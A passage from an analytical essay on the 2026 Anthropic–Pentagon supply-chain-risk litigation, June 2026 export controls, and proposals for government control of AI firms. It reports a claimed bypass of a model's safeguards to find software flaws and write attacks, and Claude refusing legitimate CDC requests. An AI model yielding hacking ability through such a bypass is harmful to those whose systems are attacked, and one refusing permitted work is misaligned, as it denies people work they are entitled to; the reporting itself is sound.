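At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind effective altruism to seize a veto, mocked its "defective altruism" and promised the troops "a better and more patriotic service". Trump did not mention effective altruism. The two men blamed different ideologies for the same refusal, which suggests that the refusal mattered more to them than the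 philosophy behind it.

Michael wrote a four-page memo afterward, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its letter of exclusion the same day.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a technology supplier. He could also have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed in its account of the case. The laws overlap, but their definitions of a supply chain risk differ:

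| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | The first two, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | A broader range of information technology |
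| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require the secretary to decide in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic filed two cases because the two laws have different rules about which courts can hear challenges, as the last row shows. Congress allowed only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under the 2018 law, but set no such limit for the older law. On March 9, Anthropic filed one case in the D.C. Circuit and another in San Francisco, where it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's statement.

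### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's statement and the designation under the older law while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order, which uses the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. As MeriTalk explained, the designation still prevented contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Civilian agencies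 could return to Claude under Lin's injunction.

Lin made her final ruling on August 27. She granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.
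3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

The officials themselves supplied much of the evidence about their motives. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also quoted Hegseth's attack on the company's "rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Hegseth's reference to effective altruism helped Anthropic because it suggested that he was punishing a viewpoint.

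The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this. The two limits had been in place for about two years while the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work, and nobody had recorded a concern about its supply chain before the dispute became public. Government lawyers also said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, but in that case signing the new terms would not have removed the danger.

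Lin's account of the motive is convincing for the two social media posts, which were meant to make an example of the company. It is less certain for the exclusion. Hegseth threatened it on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the contract term, but did not ask the company to stay silent. Lin could reply that Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, and that press coverage had irritated both sides. The speech and the refusal were so closely connected that it is hard to say what Hegseth would have done about a company that refused without speaking publicly.

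Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition. She read the law as aimed at hidden sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth had not explained which milder measures he considered. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

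The government's lawyers admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. When Lin asked at the hearing whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

Anthropic also won its due process claim, because it had received no warning or chance to respond before losing its right to compete for federal work. It lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

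### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed doubtful of Anthropic's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

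The court divided the same way on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit case in which Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to block tasks it does not want Claude to do, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking that Claude might not perform as needed.

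The harder question was whether this counted as a supply chain risk when Anthropic was not trying to harm anyone. The 2018 law defines such a risk as the risk that a person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so every act on the list implied ill intent.

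CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a lawyer at a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reasoning. The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", and neither definition mentions a motive. Under these definitions, training a model to refuse a task manipulates its design, and when a soldier asks for that task and the model refuses, the refusal denies a use. The risk therefore depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

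The law's wording gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list, the introduction of an unwanted function. If every item already implied malice, that word would add nothing. The 2018 law also covers "any person", while the older one covers only "an adversary". But a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers things similar to the items before it, and those include sabotage and malicious code.

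Henderson took the second view. She concluded from the wording and the legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

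Her warning is the best argument against the ruling. Much commercial software stops working when a license expires or too many people log in. Those features are also design choices that block some uses, so the majority's reading would include them in the definition. The main limit would then be the requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security, a question on which courts defer heavily to the Pentagon. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

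The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On due process, it found the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and given it a fair chance to contest it afterward. On the First Amendment, it found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts were applying statutes with different wording, so they disagreed less about the law than the results suggest. They clearly disagreed about the motive for the exclusion, partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defense contractor, neither of which looks like an ordinary purchasing decision. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a much more plausible step for a buyer to take against a supplier that rejected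 its terms.

### Why the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders did not matter

The majority accepted that Anthropic could have good intentions and still pose a supply chain risk. This supports Hegseth's complaint about control but not his complaint about effective altruism. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that insisted on the same two limits even if it had no tie to the movement. If Anthropic's leaders had been committed effective altruists but had signed the new contract, the case for excluding the company would have been much weaker.

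Anthropic's limits depend little on effective altruism, as its support from Catholic theologians shows. They asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because Anthropic's position agrees with Catholic teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Beliefs may still explain why the conflict occurred. Anthropic told Lin's court that giving up the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and a company without those values might have signed. Officials trying to predict which suppliers will refuse a contract term therefore have some reason to consider what the suppliers' leaders believe, although they can learn more by asking the suppliers to accept it.

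### The evidence of a security risk

The government's evidence consisted of a question about a military operation, a disputed account of the negotiations, some refusals by Claude, and a general worry about AI models that nobody fully understands.

An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports placed the operation in Venezuela, though Lin's order does not name the country. The record before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the work. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave the episode more weight because it had left the department uncertain. One question, followed by an assurance from the chief executive, is weak evidence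 that Anthropic would interfere, though a commander has reason to worry if a supplier starts asking questions during an operation.

Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025, is better evidence for the charge of a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would not work if a missile were minutes away. The offer would still have made the policy more flexible, since the limits would otherwise have had no exceptions, and it applied only to the two prohibited uses.

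The refusals are harder to assess. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. But the episode shows that safeguards meant for the public can block legitimate government work.

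Anthropic limits Claude in three ways, and the courts emphasized different ones. It trains the model to refuse some tasks and follow certain principles. The commercial version also has software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, but the government version only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Finally, customers agree to a usage policy. Lin found that the policy for military work was purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with training, which affects the model's behavior wherever it runs.

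Michael first claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off or change it during a battle. The company submitted evidence that it cannot access a model after the military installs it, and the government dropped the claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This is possible, but the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than comparable AI models.

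Testing has limits, however. If, to use invented numbers, the Pentagon gave a model 3,000 realistic requests and it refused none, testers could be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate was below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At 10,000 requests a day, that would still allow up to ten refusals daily. Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to find, because someone could design it to appear only in situations the testers had not tried. These are good reasons not to let a battle depend on any single model, but they apply equally to models from the companies that would replace Anthropic.

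### The cost of losing a supplier

Excluding Anthropic also has a downside for security, as Hegseth's six-month transition period suggests. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had started using Anthropic's new Mythos model by about mid-April. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos.

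Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could reply that using a model to look for software flaws is less dangerous than relying on it in combat. That distinction is reasonable, but it suggests that restricting Claude only in weapons and battlefield systems might have been enough. The law required Hegseth to consider narrower measures, and Lin found no sign in the record before her that he had.

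Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it about the measures. Its later growth suggests that it survived them comfortably, though Lin's injunction protected it for most of that time.

The effect on other suppliers may matter more to national security than Anthropic's losses. CCIA argues that the appeals ruling will make commercial technology companies less certain about working with the Pentagon. A company with good civilian customers might decide that a defense contract is not worth the risk of a public designation. No one has measured this effect, and trade groups have an interest in predicting it. Google and OpenAI still agreed to classified work after Anthropic's exclusion, so it did not deter the largest AI companies.

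The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is stronger than the one about sabotage because it would hold even if Claude were perfectly reliable. It justifies refusing to buy Claude, and perhaps keeping it out of weapons that other contractors build, but not calling the company an adversary or telling civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

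### Where the exclusion stands

The administration itself has disagreed about Anthropic. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. The rulings have left the government's measures in different positions:

| Measure | Position after the September ruling |
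|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin has barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under § 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful and ordered relief |
| Exclusion under § 4713 | In force |

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

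On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request.

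The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion. If Anthropic won, contractors could use Claude in defense work unless their contracts ruled it out, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

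## How governments treat concentrated control of strategic technologies

The supply chain laws let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic, but they give officials no say over who owns or runs the company. Governments do have such powers over strategic technologies, which they consider important to military strength or national security. They can screen buyers, take shares, compel a company to supply them, forbid it to sell, and decide who may see secrets. Nearly all of these powers depend on foreign ties or on conduct, so they are poorly suited to dealing with an American founder whose opinions are unwelcome.

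### Screening buyers

Four systems for screening owners matter most here:

| System | Who decides | What triggers it | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Federal agencies led by the Treasury; only the president can block a deal | A foreign buyer gains control, or certain smaller stakes in sensitive businesses | Kunlun, a Chinese company, agreed in 2019 to sell the dating app Grindr |
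| US rules on foreign ownership, control or influence | The Pentagon's security agency for contractors | A foreign interest could sway a company that handles secrets | The US arm of Britain's BAE Systems works under an agreement that limits its parent's role |
| UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A cabinet minister | Any buyer, even a British one, gains control or influence | Chinese-owned Nexperia had to sell most of a Welsh chip factory after a 2022 order |
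| EU investment screening | National governments, with advice from the European Commission | An investor from outside the EU | Germany stopped a Chinese-owned company from buying a chip factory in 2022 |

CFIUS has no power over the Amodeis or Sam Altman, because they are Americans, and it had none over Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic. It could have examined the later sale of his shares to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund. But it usually reviews small stakes only if they bring a board seat, a part in decisions or access to secret technical information, so it normally doesn't review non-voting shares without these rights.

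The rules for contractors let officials separate ownership from control. If a foreigner owns most of a company that does classified work, the Pentagon can require the owner to hand its votes to cleared American citizens, who then run the business. The owner still receives the profits but has almost no say in the company. Anthropic passed this kind of check in the process of getting a top secret clearance. The method would work just as well on domestic owners, but the rules apply only to foreign ones.

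The British law goes furthest. Buyers must notify the government of deals in 17 fields, including AI, and the minister can review an unreported deal up to five years later. In 2022 the government imposed conditions on Epiris, a British private equity firm, when it bought a maker of radios for the emergency services. One of the law's thresholds is more than half of the votes, so a similar American law might have let officials review the Anthropic founders' acquisition of 50.1% of the general vote. But the law applies only to acquisitions, so it doesn't cover a founder who has always held control and changes his mind about the military.

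EU countries run their own screening of foreign investment, and the Commission can only advise. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory in every member state.

### Governments as shareholders

China's government often buys about 1% of an internet company and receives far more rights than a stake that size would normally carry. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Officials can pressure a company without owning any of it, but a director hears about decisions before the company makes them.

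The US government acquired similar rights in June 2025, when President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. In return the government received a golden share, a single share that pays no dividends but lets the president appoint a director and veto moves such as relocating the headquarters or shifting production abroad. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned the company that Trump would use his veto, and it dropped the plan.

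Two months after the steel deal, the government converted grants into shares of the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9% stake according to Tom's Hardware. The stake is worth billions of dollars but gives the government much less control, because it has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Earlier that August, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. After Tan met Trump, the government got its shares and Tan kept his job. Trump got the deal without ever identifying a law that would have let him remove Tan.

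In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) collects criticisms of the Intel deal. Two former officials who ran the government's chip subsidies asked whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". Steven Rattner, who oversaw the rescue of General Motors under President Obama, called Trump's dealings with companies extortion. Avi-Yonah finds some of the complaints exaggerated, since Intel's main competitor, TSMC, grew with heavy support from Taiwan's government. The government's conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, and it would be worse at an AI company whose products the government also has to judge for safety.

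The practice has spread anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares.

### Compelling a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or departments acting for him, order a company to accept a contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. They can do this only if they find that the contract is necessary for national defense, a term Congress has defined to include some civilian emergencies. In March 2020 Trump used the law to order General Motors to make ventilators.

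In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's two limits. It is doubtful that this would have worked. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item ordered, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never made. The Pentagon could have replied that deleting two sentences from a contract doesn't create a new product, and Commerce could have tried to override the refusal. Anthropic's argument would have been strongest for limits it had trained into the model, because removing those would have required new work.

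This law still fits Hegseth's complaint about control best. It addresses refusals to supply, applies to domestic companies, and doesn't require officials to call anyone an adversary.

### The June 2026 export controls

On June 12, 2026, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

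Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had issued the directive because someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

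Press reports described a more serious problem, a method that unlocked the models' ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Officials did not publish their evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell which account was more accurate.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the controls on Mythos. DW reported that he lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and fix them. Customers regained access to Fable on July 1.

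The order stretched the law in several ways. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters that impose license requirements, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that they usually concern specific customers, such as Chinese chip firms suspected of weapons work. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner on Earth. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two further novelties:

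- Lutnick treated the model itself as controlled technology. The previous administration's rule, which this one had stopped enforcing, covered only model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- He treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.

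A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order or were required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

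Some observers suspected that the controls were a continuation of the government's fight with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and interpreted the controls as an attempt to hurt a company they disliked. But on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. So officials were also worried about the abilities of a model from a company they got along with. The difference in treatment still needs explaining, because OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own. Lutnick also lifted the order within three weeks, while the same people still ran Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their philosophy was the danger.

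### Voluntary access that may work as licensing

Ten days before the export controls, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified process, led by the National Security Agency, that tests models' hacking abilities to determine which models the framework covers. The order leaves the key term, "covered frontier model", undefined. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly provides no authority for mandatory licensing.

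Critics argue that it works as licensing anyway. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on June 26, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later made it in more detail. Companies had seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market. When the government then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company complied, and Altman announced the delay as "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wide release. A company that expects punishment for launching without approval will behave much as if it needed a license.

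One legal argument against this view is that Trump can't create a licensing system by himself. A Just Security article argues that courts would immediately stop any permit requirement without a basis in statute. But a judge can only review an order that someone challenges, and a company that accepts a request has no order to challenge. The critics' only evidence so far is that one company complied during a hold of about two weeks, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to want a cautious launch. We would learn more if a company declined the government's request and released its model.

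The secrecy is the more troubling part. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and refused to publish it. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president approves the Republican Party as a trusted partner but leaves out the Democrats, or delays a model while a competitor he has invested in goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. But while the criteria are secret, officials could penalize a company for its chief executive's opinions without ever having to admit it, because a rejected company can't show that it met the criteria, as it could if they were published.

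### Clearances and beliefs

Security clearances are the main tool the US government applies to individuals. Officials assess applicants under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign contacts, debts, drug use, crime and careless handling of secrets, but do not mention moral philosophy. The guideline on allegiance concerns sabotage, espionage and support for overthrowing the government by force.

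A person's beliefs can still matter if they predict conduct. An applicant who told investigators he would leak a secret whenever leaking it did more good than harm would probably be refused a clearance, and should be. Bankman-Fried's reported view that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his philosophy would raise the same doubt. Officials would be judging a stated willingness to break rules, which many effective altruists reject and which is also found among plenty of people outside the movement.

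The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, shows how hard it can be to separate security concerns from policy disagreements. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954. A review board had found him loyal but called his attitude to the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners instead based their decision on his character and his Communist associates, though many scientists believed he was being punished for advising against the weapon. The government annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

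Someone who loses a security clearance keeps their shares and can keep their job, as long as the company excludes them from classified work. But the senior manager responsible for a cleared company must have a clearance, so officials can make the company choose between its chief executive and its classified contracts by refusing the executive one. Officials have wide freedom to refuse, since the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should generally not second-guess the decision.

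The Constitution restricts broader exclusions based on belief or membership. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred Communist Party members from leading labor unions, because it punished a group of people without trial. Two years later the Court struck down a ban on party members working in defense plants, even though officials at the time regarded the party as an arm of a hostile foreign power. Given that precedent, a law excluding effective altruists from AI companies would almost certainly fail. Hendrycks's proposal to block "utilitarian insider threats" would meet the same obstacle unless officials could point to something a person had done or planned to do. The Court also ruled in 1996 that governments generally can't end a contractor's work in retaliation for speech, a protection close to the one Judge Lin applied in Anthropic's case.

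### Elon Musk and Starlink

Elon Musk's control of SpaceX shows how governments treat similar power when effective altruism isn't the issue. He held about 79% of the company's votes, according to press reports in 2025. SpaceX launches many of America's military satellites and runs Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army came to depend on after Russia invaded in 2022. Musk has praised longtermism, but critics of his wartime decisions have mostly objected to one man having so much power.

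In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut service in parts of Ukraine in September 2022, disrupting a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

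Musk's decision was much closer to a veto over military operations than anything Anthropic has done. He ruled on a particular attack just before it was due to happen, whereas Anthropic announced two prohibited uses in advance and never objected to an operation. The comparison is inexact because Ukraine was the customer in 2022 and no Pentagon contract covered the service there.

The US government responded by buying Starlink's services. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, and it also buys Starshield, a version for governments. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime. European governments chose to reduce their dependence on Musk. In December 2024 the EU signed contracts for its own network of about 290 satellites, which it doesn't expect to be ready until around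 2030.

Nobody made Musk sell his shares. When he and Trump quarreled publicly in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then changed his mind. Officials who reviewed the contracts reportedly concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them.

The contrast with Anthropic comes partly from different administrations and personalities. SpaceX also agreed to terms the Pentagon could accept, while Anthropic turned down the ones it was offered. But the Pentagon could find other language models within months, and nobody could replace SpaceX's rockets that quickly. This suggests, uncomfortably, that a government treats owners more gently the more it depends on them.

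### A domestic owner whose views worry officials

No American law lets officials remove a domestic owner because of what that person believes. Officials can stop buying from the company, refuse a security clearance, compel the company to provide some supplies, or restrict some of its exports. The president can't simply seize the company either. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

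Congress has given the government authority to seize companies before. In 1944 Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, defied wartime labor orders because he fiercely opposed unions, and soldiers carried him out of his office in his chair. The government acted because he defied the orders, not because of his opinions. The law behind most wartime seizures expired after the war.

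In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain a veto over decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, because he feared that its Chinese owner was moving technology abroad. No sale had prompted the intervention. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive after finding reason to doubt how he was running the company. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, car factories ran short of them, and the minister suspended his order in November. The minister and the court could both intervene because of the chief executive's conduct, and the same laws would apply to a Dutch owner.

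The government's lack of power over beliefs is therefore deliberate, and Americans would give up a lot by granting it that power. The weakness of its powers over conduct is harder to defend. An American founder could lawfully release a model that his own staff considered dangerous, and the only quick federal response would be an improvised one like Lutnick's.

### Public shares and golden shares

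Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies of half their equity, paid in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the resulting fund, which his office values at $7 trillion. Sanders wrote that this would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, according to Fortune (2026). In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author share Sanders's fear of concentrated power but reject his remedy.

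The fund is meant to give the public both control of AI companies and income from them, but raising the income would reduce the control. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion at first, or roughly $1,000 per American. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a public owner would have to sell shares to raise money. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in a company would fall from 50% to about 30% after a decade (50 × 0.95¹⁰).

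Altman prefers something much smaller. He pitched a government stake to Trump's officials in early 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a stake of 5%, with other companies to give the same. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the others had shown interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit an OpenAI model. At the company's $852 billion valuation, 5% is worth about $43 billion, so a safety delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the Treasury more than $4 billion.

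Such a small stake would bring hardly any control. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the general vote, which the founders control anyway. Tech Policy Press published a warning that companies might welcome such stakes as "political insurance", along with a call for any public stake to come with a firm rule against immunity from lawsuits, antitrust law or safety regulation.

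Avi-Yonah would give the government a golden share in each leading AI company, because he cares more about control than revenue. This fits the problem better, because a veto can cover specific decisions, such as moving a model's weights abroad or releasing a model that failed its tests. A holder with no money at stake also has no financial reason to approve a launch, the same principle behind Anthropic's trust. The weakness is that a president could use the veto to punish a company. Trump controls the golden share in U.S. Steel, and a similar share in Anthropic would have given him an easier way to punish it than any he used in 2026. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites the Pentagon dispute as a reason to keep the government a neutral regulator rather than an owner.

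### Nationalization or a power to halt

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Congress set a precedent with nuclear energy in 1946, when it gave a civilian commission ownership of nearly all the country's bomb-grade material and the plants that made it. But the government had built that industry itself, whereas it would owe the owners of AI companies fair compensation. At recent valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $2.4 trillion. The government would also have to keep the researchers, who could resign, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023.

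Nationalization would end private control of a technology but leave control concentrated. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. If Dario Amodei has too much power over a military technology, nationalization would transfer that power to the White House, and fewer outsiders would be able to refuse its demands.

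Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a narrower power in *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, published by AI Frontiers. He thinks taxes can deal with inequality and a right to pause AI can deal with catastrophic risk, without the damage nationalization would do. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would create a similar power, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to build in the means to do it.

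The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, generally for models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times the daily AI revenue of a company at the threshold, but about 7% of the daily revenue of a hypothetical company making $100 billion a year, which might decide to pay it.

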